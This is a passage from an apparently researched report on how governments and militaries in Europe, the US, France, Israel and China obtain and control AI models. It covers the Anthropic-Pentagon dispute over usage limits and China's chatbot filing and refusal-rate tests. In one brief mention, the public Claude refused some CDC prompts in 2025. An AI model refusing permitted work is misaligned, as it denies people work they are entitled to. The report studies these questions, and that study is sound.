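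Germany had a similar candidate in Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019. In November 2023 the company announced a funding package of more than $500 million, led by German firms such as Bosch and the Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets. Only about €110 million of this bought shares, and much of the rest was research funding and promised business. Politicians celebrated the package as proof that Germany could compete. Within a year the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model was not enough of a business on its own. Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build foundation models and instead sold software that helps governments and companies use whichever model they prefer.

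In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere, the national champions of Germany and Canada, announced that they would merge, with the Schwarz Group investing heavily in the combined business. Canada had already promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing. German customers may get better models, and their supplier will still not be American. But despite the public enthusiasm of 2023, Germany will share control with investors and a government across the Atlantic.

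Mistral's early models were good and free to download, which quickly attracted developers and investors. This is a more likely explanation for its success than better support from France. Bpifrance backed the company before it had released a model, but it was only one of several investors, so its money probably wasn't decisive.

### Shared European computing

The European Union supports AI developers without having to choose a champion. Its AI factories are staffed supercomputing centres that researchers and small companies can use free or cheaply. The EU had selected 19 by October 2025. Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, one of the EU's shared supercomputers, when it released its first model in 2023, so shared public computing has helped at least one serious developer.

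A start-up has to apply, wait its turn and finish within its allocation, which suits experiments better than a service that must run every day. The planned gigafactories are meant to address the shortage of scale. Each would have around 100,000 advanced chips, about four times as many as the largest AI factories, and most of the chips will probably come from Nvidia. The gigafactories would give European developers more room to train models, but they would not have solved Aleph Alpha's problem, which was a lack of customers for its model.

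### Control, cost and survival

| | Public laboratory (Apertus) | State-owned developers (TII, HUMAIN) | State venture fund (UK) | Private champion (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Universities, within public budgets | Government bodies and a sovereign wealth fund | Each company's founders and investors | Founders and private investors |
| Public money disclosed | 20 million francs and over 10 million GPU-hours | $300 million pledged for open models in Abu Dhabi | £500 million | Minority investments and contracts |
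| Openness | Weights, data and methods | Some weights and some data | Left to each company | Some weights |
| Main threat | Falling too far behind | Loss of American chips, or a change in royal priorities | Foreign takeover of the successes | Running out of private capital |

Gulf states have the most control over their AI projects, but the Swiss public would keep the most if a project failed. If the Swiss government cancelled Apertus, Ticino could keep its copy and another team could continue from the published code and data. If a British company supported by the fund went bankrupt, the public might be left with little beyond the experience its engineers had gained.

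A grant can keep a model going after everyone has stopped using it, so survival is also a weaker sign of success in a public laboratory than in a company. The Swiss team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027, and Lavrovsky concedes that people already argue about how much of the country's public computing Apertus should take. Other scientists who use Alps lose the GPU-hours spent on it.

### How to tell whether a public programme worked

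Regular use by public bodies would be the most direct evidence. An agency should report how many tasks its staff complete with the model each month, and whether they keep using it once free access ends. Downloads and memoranda do not show regular use, and neither do pilots, since civil servants will often try a tool when asked.

A successful programme should also replace something. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) lists 22 decisions by European public bodies between 2005 and 2025 to move away from dominant software. Before 2020 the bodies mostly gave cost or dependence on one vendor as the reason, and since then most have cited digital sovereignty. None of the cases concerns an AI model, and because Sarkar chose them for variety, they cannot show how often such moves succeed. But the change of motive matters for judging results, because an office that switches for sovereignty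 may call the move a success even if the new product is worse and more expensive, while an office trying to save money would notice that it had failed.

A national model reduces dependence on foreign technology only if it replaces a service that created that dependence. In Ticino, Apertus replaced a French open model and reduced the need for DeepL, a German online translator. That may have improved privacy and transparency, but it did little to reduce Swiss dependence on the United States.

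Running costs need the same care, because a price per token says nothing about quality. Liip set up its two Zurich services to cost about the same per question. If it succeeded, a good answer from Apertus costs

0.866 ÷ 0.592 ≈ 1.46

times as much as one from OpenAI's model. The samples are small, with 287 answers from Apertus 1.5 and 216 from its rival, and the users didn't ask the two versions the same questions. Still, a premium of nearly half is a figure a city council could debate. Some might consider it a fair price for control, and others would prefer to spend the money on staff.

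The hardest test of a national model is to compare it with what else the same budget could have bought. A government could give one team its national model and another the best open model available, with equal money to adapt each to the same public task. Artificialy's translation benchmark came close to this, but only Apertus received extra training. If the national model did better, or lost narrowly but offered openness that a public agency could show it needed, the case for training it would be strong. If it lost badly on Swiss, Arabic or British work, the state would do better to keep the supercomputer and the engineers but stop training base models.

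## How the American, French and Israeli militaries obtain AI models

An army has stronger reasons than a city council to want its own AI model, because much of its data is secret and a supplier that interrupted service during an operation could lead to deaths. The third disputed question is whether armed forces can still rely on commercial models. The American military does, and buys from several companies. The French military runs a French company's models on state-controlled computers. The Israeli military also uses commercial services, but one of its intelligence units has reportedly trained its own language model.

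### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

The Pentagon usually starts working with an American developer through a prototype contract, which lets it try a technology without most of the usual purchasing rules and order more if the trial succeeds. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after a similar one with OpenAI (CDAO, 2025). Each contract lasts two years and is worth up to $200 million (Bowden, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, 2025).

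The $800 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the start. Even the full amount would equal only about 17 hours of the combined 2025 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The Pentagon was therefore a prestigious customer for the four AI developers but did not finance their models.

The developer also needs security approval. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data, and levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic got a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and Claude received approval for levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In March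 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

Most soldiers use AI models through a contractor such as Palantir and never deal with the developer. The contractor builds the model into a larger product, like the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version before it goes into use. Once a version is in use, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type.

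Finally, the military and the developer agree on what the military may do with the model. Anthropic limits the public version of Claude through training, safeguards that can block harmful requests, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores, so the usage policy for military customers was only a promise in a contract. A tailored model matters as much as a permissive contract because the public version can refuse requests, as it did in 2025 with some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

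### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's new platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

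On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Around the same time, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the negotiations, wrote that the question raised the concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

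Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

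Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he shared Anthropic's limits on military AI use (Michigan Public, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, 2026), but OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

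| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Suspended the designation under a 2010 law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit (a federal appeals court) | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 law |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Ruled the 2010-law designation and the wider bans illegal |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the 2018-law designation by two votes to one |

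The laws define the risk differently. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and the California court saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", and the D.C. Circuit's majority held that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the 2010 law.

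The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. The California court concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would rehear the case (Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s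 Case Next?*).

### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon objected to a company being able to veto lawful operations that elected leaders had approved. An official told Axios in February that the two limits had large grey areas and that negotiating each case was unworkable (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is right, a military commander would understandably object.

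The government also responded to the point that Anthropic cannot change a model once the Pentagon has it. It argued that the military needs new versions, and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that uses any commercial developer's models depends on that developer for new versions, even if it holds a copy of the current weights.

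Amodei defended Anthropic's limits partly by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, and that AI allows surveillance on a scale that existing law was not written for. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. By this reasoning, the Pentagon could buy elsewhere if it disliked the terms, and did not need to give Anthropic a label designed for saboteurs.

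The government's conduct supports Anthropic's case against the label. Days before Hegseth called the company a danger, he threatened to compel it to provide its services because they were essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defence, and conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

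Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, wrote that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That could make suppliers more obedient but less willing to tell the Pentagon what their models cannot do safely.

Both Anthropic and the Pentagon accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use AI in the two ways Anthropic had ruled out, so in practice they disagreed about who would decide borderline cases. The military had good reason to want that settled before an operation, but it could have settled it by ending the contract.

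### Maven and the cost of replacing Claude

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Claude was part of Maven, which supplied targeting information during the campaign, and the military planned to keep using Claude until a replacement was ready, according to a Washington Post report relayed by McNamee. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon kept using a product in wartime after formally declaring it a security risk, which is strong evidence that the military depended on it.

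Maven sorted intelligence and helped to rank targets, and Claude could summarise information but could not fire a weapon. The public does not know which of Maven's tasks Claude performed, how often analysts corrected it, or whether its output affected any particular strike. Anthropic may not know either, because it cannot see the military's prompts. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab. Newsweek reported that the strike killed about 120 children.

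To replace a model, engineers have to remove each of its connections separately, and the new model must pass its own security reviews. Users also have to relearn what to distrust, because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, as Scientific American explained.

On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The report came just over seven months after Hegseth's announcement and more than a month after the planned end date.

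Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said some Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men had an interest in presenting the change favorably, and neither offered measurements. But no public evidence contradicts them, and the Pentagon completed the change in a year when it fought a war.

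Michael also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. On 1 May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of these companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so the agreements do not give the Pentagon eight interchangeable models.

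Still, OpenAI, Google and xAI give the Pentagon alternatives if one developer falls behind or refuses its terms. They would help less if several developers objected to the same use, which is possible because OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's limits. Outsiders may not learn of such a disagreement early. In July, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) said the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public how it used these tools.

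The military's own networks may limit its use of AI more than its suppliers do. One anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents or connect the model to their email. This is one person's estimate. A model the Pentagon trained itself would face the same restrictions.

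### France's military computing and Mistral's models

The French military relies on a private company, Mistral, to train large general models and on a defence agency, AMIAD, to adapt and run models. The armed forces ministry set up AMIAD in 2024. The agency's supercomputer, Asgard, is in the Mont-Valérien fort outside Paris and has no connection to the internet, so engineers can use secret data to train and test models. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services. AMIAD manages the agreement, and the models run on infrastructure under French control.

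The arrangement gives the ministry the low cost and privacy of a locally hosted model, and the American government could not have it switched off. The hardware is less secure from American control, because the American company HPE and France's Orange supplied Asgard, which uses Nvidia chips.

The ministry has not published the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral forbids any military uses, who owns the models that AMIAD adapts, or whether the forces could keep them after the agreement ended. Mistral seems unlikely to object to weapons work in general, because it has a partnership with Helsing, a German company that makes military drones, but its policy could change under new managers or owners. If the two sides fell out, AMIAD could continue with the models whose weights Mistral has already released. It would have to maintain them alone or turn to a foreign supplier, because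 France has no other developer of similar standing.

### Israel's own model and its American cloud

In March 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had built a large language model. The unit, which intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence, trained it on Arabic phone calls and messages, many of them from Palestinians in the occupied territories. The report relied on anonymous sources and on a public talk by a former military intelligence technologist. It did not establish whether the unit had started using the model.

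The unit reportedly built its own model because existing ones had learned mostly from standard written Arabic, and it wanted one that understood spoken dialects. Suitable training data, such as private calls, was not available on the web. The unit trained the model on about 100 billion words, less than 1 percent of what the Swiss used for Apertus. The model was therefore probably a specialist tool, and it is not evidence that a military unit could match a frontier developer.

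Israel's Unit 8200 lacked some of the expertise it needed, so after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, it drew on reservists who worked for companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Conscription gave Israel temporary access to engineers it might not have been able to hire, but when reservists return to their jobs, someone else has to maintain what they built. Supporters of an American military programme have not solved the problem of hiring such engineers.

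With its own model, the unit is bound only by the state's rules, not by a supplier's terms. No company can object to training the model on private conversations or using it to pick out suspects. Critics of the project warned about privacy and false accusations. Anthropic's terms might not have protected Palestinians anyway, because its limit on mass surveillance covered Americans.

Israel still depends on American companies for other services. In September 2025 Microsoft enforced its terms by cutting off a unit of the Israeli defence ministry from some storage and AI services. The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200 was keeping vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. By the time Microsoft acted, Unit 8200 had reportedly moved the data out and was planning to use Amazon's cloud.

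Microsoft could act because the service ran in its own data centres. Anthropic could not do the same with copies of Claude on classified American networks, although the Pentagon treated the company as the greater threat. A supplier's control over how a military uses its model can therefore depend more on where the model runs than on what the contract forbids.

### Weights, terms and the ability to switch

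| | United States | France | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of weights | Copies run on classified networks, but companies train every new version | Copies can run on state-controlled machines, and Mistral trains the large general models | Unit 8200 presumably holds the weights of its own model |
| Terms of use | "Any lawful use" in new contracts since January 2026 | Not fully public | The state's own rules for its model, suppliers' terms for cloud services |
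| Ability to switch | Several American suppliers, though replacing Claude took about seven months | One leading French developer, with its open models as a fallback | Cloud data moved quickly, but a specialist Arabic model would be hard to buy |

The United States can switch suppliers most easily because it has several strong developers at home. France has more control over where its models run but fewer alternatives if its supplier refuses or fails. Israel has the most freedom in how it uses its own model, at least for one kind of intelligence work, but still depends on foreign suppliers for other uses.

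The American, French and Israeli cases offer little support for a military programme to train a frontier model from scratch. The Pentagon lost its main supplier and found others. France seems to need secure computers and people who can adapt models more than it needs another developer like Mistral. Israel's Unit 8200 had a better reason to train its own model, because its data was secret and no company had similar data. The same reasoning could apply to training models on sonar recordings or radar signals, though these models would be much smaller than a general chatbot.

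The Pentagon could reduce much of the remaining risk by requiring every developer, by contract, to let it keep and adapt the latest approved version of its model for a year after any break. That would have covered the seven months the Pentagon needed to replace Claude, without the government having to train a model or call its supplier a saboteur. The military might remove safeguards during that year, so a company with firm limits might refuse to sign, but the Pentagon would learn of the refusal before it had built the model into Maven.

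## How the Chinese military obtains AI models

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also depend on outside suppliers for AI. State-owned arms makers win the largest known contracts, but hundreds of other companies now sell AI products to the PLA, and some of these products are built on open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. Suppliers can use an open-weight model without its developer's consent or knowledge, so a military tender that names a model proves little about the model's developer.

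### Military-civil fusion and the tender system

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military modernisation. It reversed a policy from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military-linked state companies to make civilian goods to help the economy and make the arms industry more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy. Its main aims are to give the PLA access to civilian technology and to make defence companies compete. Officials now use the term less often in public, but McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, see no change in the goals.

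For unclassified work, a PLA unit publishes a request, companies and universities bid, and the PLA then announces the winner. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. None was for a major weapons system. The requests were surprisingly explicit about sensitive needs, probably because the PLA wanted to attract companies that had never worked for it. The findings are hard to check because the documents are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually.

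A small public contract can be worth more to a company than it pays, because it can lead to invitation-only work, which may be more profitable than civilian sales. Registered military suppliers can also receive subsidies.

### Who wins the contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, all at CSET, used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winners. They credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies where the subsidiaries' websites named the parents, then examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

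Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with long-standing defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, whose products include military radars, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. But 243 of the 338 organisations, or 72 percent, were companies that report no state ownership on their websites, which the study calls nontraditional vendors. Together they won more contracts than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions.

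| Supplier | Contracts won | Known value ($ million) | Average value ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | about 410 | 242.9 | 747,340 |
| Research institutions | 423 | 43.4 | 161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | 100.8 | 170,048 |

The figure of 410 contracts is an estimate. Dividing the total value of the state-owned enterprises' contracts by the average value gives 325 contracts with a published price, which is 79 percent of all their contracts.

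Nontraditional vendors therefore won almost half of the PLA contracts in the table but only 26 percent of the known value. On average, each won about three contracts in two years. Research institutes belonging to state-owned enterprises won only 121 contracts, but these were worth $132.9 million, more than the known contracts of all 243 nontraditional vendors combined.

McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, almost the same as state-owned enterprises at 63 percent. These similar rates don't establish that competition is fair, because the notices list only the three most competitive bids. A small company that regularly came fifth would not appear among the losers.

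### How private the new suppliers are

The classification of companies relies on what they disclose on their websites. A company might leave out a state shareholder but is unlikely to invent one, so the method probably overstates the number of companies without state owners. It would also miss most indirect holdings, such as the 18.1 percent of Moonshot that government bodies own through investment partnerships.

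iFlytek Digital, the most successful nontraditional vendor, won 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and helped build the state's surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek Digital still counts as nontraditional because its website mentions no state owner.

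A few such cases would not overturn the main finding. Nontraditional vendors would keep their majority among the 338 unless at least 74 of the 243 were misclassified. Their lead in contracts is less secure, because state-owned enterprises would match them in contracts won if about 56 average-sized nontraditional vendors, or 23 percent, were really state-owned. That is possible, given how common state investment is in China, but it also depends on how large a stake counts as state ownership.

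McFaul and colleagues accept that many of these vendors have hidden or informal ties to the state, but they were more interested in whether the PLA was using new suppliers than in whether those suppliers were truly private. A company's age is useful evidence of whether it is a new supplier, and two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010. The vendors' earlier sales to the PLA would be better evidence, since a private company that has supplied the military for fifteen years is not a new supplier.

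The public contract notices that list prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending runs to several hundred billion dollars a year. The notices leave out classified work, and established defence companies probably do most of it. If so, the notices make newcomers look more important than they are.

### Requests for DeepSeek and other language models

The award notices cover everything from drone simulators to logistics software, so they are a poor measure of the PLA's use of language models. Cheung and Lau (2025) provide more direct evidence in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation study. They found dozens of documents from a six-month period on a PLA procurement platform explicitly requesting tools based on DeepSeek's models. The platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these documents are a tiny share of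 the total.

Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. Cheung and Lau suggest that private companies adapt to new technology faster than state-owned enterprises. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a privately owned company that builds its computing systems mainly around Huawei's chips. It is cleared for classified projects and also sells hardware to a state-owned missile maker.

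Military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some at the National University of Defense Technology praise its low computing needs, which could suit drones that lose contact with their base. Others report unstable results, including overly aggressive choices of targets, and complain that tests have used too few samples. Some of the technical claims are also doubtful. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at an artillery academy called DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones and recommended the "more compact" V3. But R1 was built on V3 and the full models are the same size, so the experts may have meant a smaller derivative.

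CSET later found PLA requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a PLA unit that wanted DeepSeek for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis. Other units wanted it for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack" systems. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA "is deploying" these models, but their examples are requests, which don't show whether the units received the products or whether the products worked.

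A joint report by two US House committees gave more examples in November 2026. They included a 2024 request for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A more recent notice required models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to run on an internal network with no internet access. Naming four model families in one project suggests that the PLA wants to avoid relying on a single developer, which the Pentagon regretted doing with Anthropic.

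### How a model reaches the PLA without its developer's consent

A military can obtain an open-weight model through a contractor known as an integrator. After the developer publishes the weights, the integrator downloads them and copies them to a network with no internet connection. It then links the model to the military's documents or trains it further on them, and sells the finished system with servers and support. The developer receives no payment, does not see the prompts and cannot switch the model off.

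A licence can forbid military use, but the ban is hard to enforce on a secret network. DeepSeek's original licence for V3 ruled out military use. It released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no such limit. That choice made military use easier, along with every other use, and is not evidence that DeepSeek had the PLA in mind.

American models have reached Chinese military researchers in the same way. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it very likely that the PLA and Chinese defence companies had adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work. In one CSET example, a PLA laboratory wanted to use "DeepSeek-70B". This is presumably the version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1, which would make it partly American.

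Keeping a model closed offers only limited protection against use by the Chinese military. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This use does not show that OpenAI works for the PLA, and a tender that only names DeepSeek is likewise not enough to show that DeepSeek does.

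Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States and had never paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. A PLA integrator that had only downloaded the weights could truthfully say the same about payment and contracts.

Direct contact between a developer and the military would be better evidence of cooperation than another tender naming a model such as Zhipu's GLM, which the military can download without visiting the company. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. They did not report what the visitors discussed, which could have been anything from a sale to joint work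 on cyberattacks.

### The American list of Chinese military companies

Congress ordered the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies, which include firms that the Chinese military controls and firms that contribute to China's defence industry. The Pentagon does not need proof of a military contract to list a firm. On 8 June 2026 it added 65 entities and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The additions included Alibaba and Baidu. Tencent had been on the list since 2025.

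Fortune (2026) reported that the listing has few immediate legal effects but that the Pentagon increasingly uses it to limit companies' access to military contracts and research funding. The listing can also damage a company's reputation with American partners.

Alibaba rejected the label, saying it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu said there was "no credible justification" for adding Baidu to the list, according to Global Times' *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026). Alibaba sued two weeks later. According to Tang's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), the Pentagon argued that Alibaba had ties to the agency that supervises state-owned enterprises and contributed to the defence industry through its affiliation with the industry ministry. Alibaba denied any relationship with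 the agency. It argued that the ministry was a regulator, not an affiliate, and that every company in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules.

Alibaba has the stronger argument if regulation is the Pentagon's only evidence, because the same reasoning would cover almost any technology company in China. The Pentagon may have stronger, unpublished evidence. In October a federal judge ordered the government to stop enforcing a related ban on Pentagon business with companies that lobbied for Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The order did not decide whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

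### Chinese and American dependence compared

The Chinese and US militaries both rely on companies for their best general-purpose models. In a report on China, the Pentagon attributed the country's progress on language models in 2024 to its commercial and academic sectors, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

The PLA's access to existing models looks more secure than the Pentagon's. Anthropic could refuse two uses of Claude because the Pentagon needed its agreement, but DeepSeek cannot block uses of a model that an integrator has already downloaded. Both militaries still depend on companies for new versions. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the PLA would have to deal with them directly, and outsiders might then learn whether a Chinese developer can refuse the military.

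The PLA is in a weaker position on chips. Many of its requests require domestic technology, but CSET found hundreds from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed hardware. One laboratory wanted sixteen of Nvidia's export-controlled H100 chips, which could run or adapt a 70-billion-parameter model but would be too few to train a frontier one. The requests show that the PLA wants American chips, but not how many it has or how much it needs them.

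The best measure of a military's dependence on a model is what happens when it loses that model. The United States has one such case, the replacement of Claude. Independent figures on analysts' speed and accuracy before, during and after the change would show whether it disrupted operations. China has no comparable public case. Test reports would help by showing which systems entered service, and payments from integrators to DeepSeek or Alibaba would be evidence of a relationship, which a download is not. Outsiders are unlikely to see either. They could more easily track whether PLA units renew their contracts after the first three to six months, since a unit that pays again has probably found a use for the model.

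## What the Chinese state can see and stop

The Chinese state holds about 5% of DeepSeek, nearly all of it without voting rights, but it has other ways to oversee a developer. Officials review chatbots before launch, mainly to check what the chatbots say. In 2026 they also tightened their control over developers' investors, researchers and foreign buyers. They have published much less about dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

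### How a company files a model

China began registering algorithms in March 2022, starting with those that recommend videos and news. Companies had to report such an algorithm within ten working days of offering the service, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The rules for generative AI are stricter, because a company must file before launch.

Their legal basis is the Interim Measures, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, signed first. Its draft that April had required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible to meet. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version was softer. The Measures cover all generative AI services offered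 to the public in mainland China, but only those that could sway opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing.

A company that built, fine-tuned or hosts its own model must make a full filing. A company whose app only calls a model already on the register needs just a lighter registration, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* Companies that sell programmers access to a model also count as providers, even if they have no chatbot of their own.

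The next step is a security assessment, based mainly on a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. According to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, developers must show how they avoid 31 categories of risk, from discrimination and psychological harm to violating "core socialist values". They also keep a list of forbidden keywords and update it weekly.

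Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance firm, describes two of the tests. In the first, the developer collects at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and tries 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 285 (95 percent). In the second, the developer tries 300 legitimate questions, and the model may refuse no more than 15. A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political.

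These tests are fairly loose. If the 300 questions are a random sample, a model that refuses only 93 percent of forbidden questions would still pass about one time in ten, and its developer could test it again. Even a model that meets the standard may answer one forbidden question in twenty, which is a lot for a service with millions of users. This helps explain why developers also need keyword filters.

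The company submits its documents to the local CAC office, which forwards them to the central office for final approval. Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months. ChinaTalk's interviewees said the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing, so a developer can't be sure what officials will ask for next.

Specialists disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many companies now only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which works like a licence. Sheehan's account fits full filings better, because those require a company to wait for approval before launching. Zhang's could be accurate for the lighter procedure.

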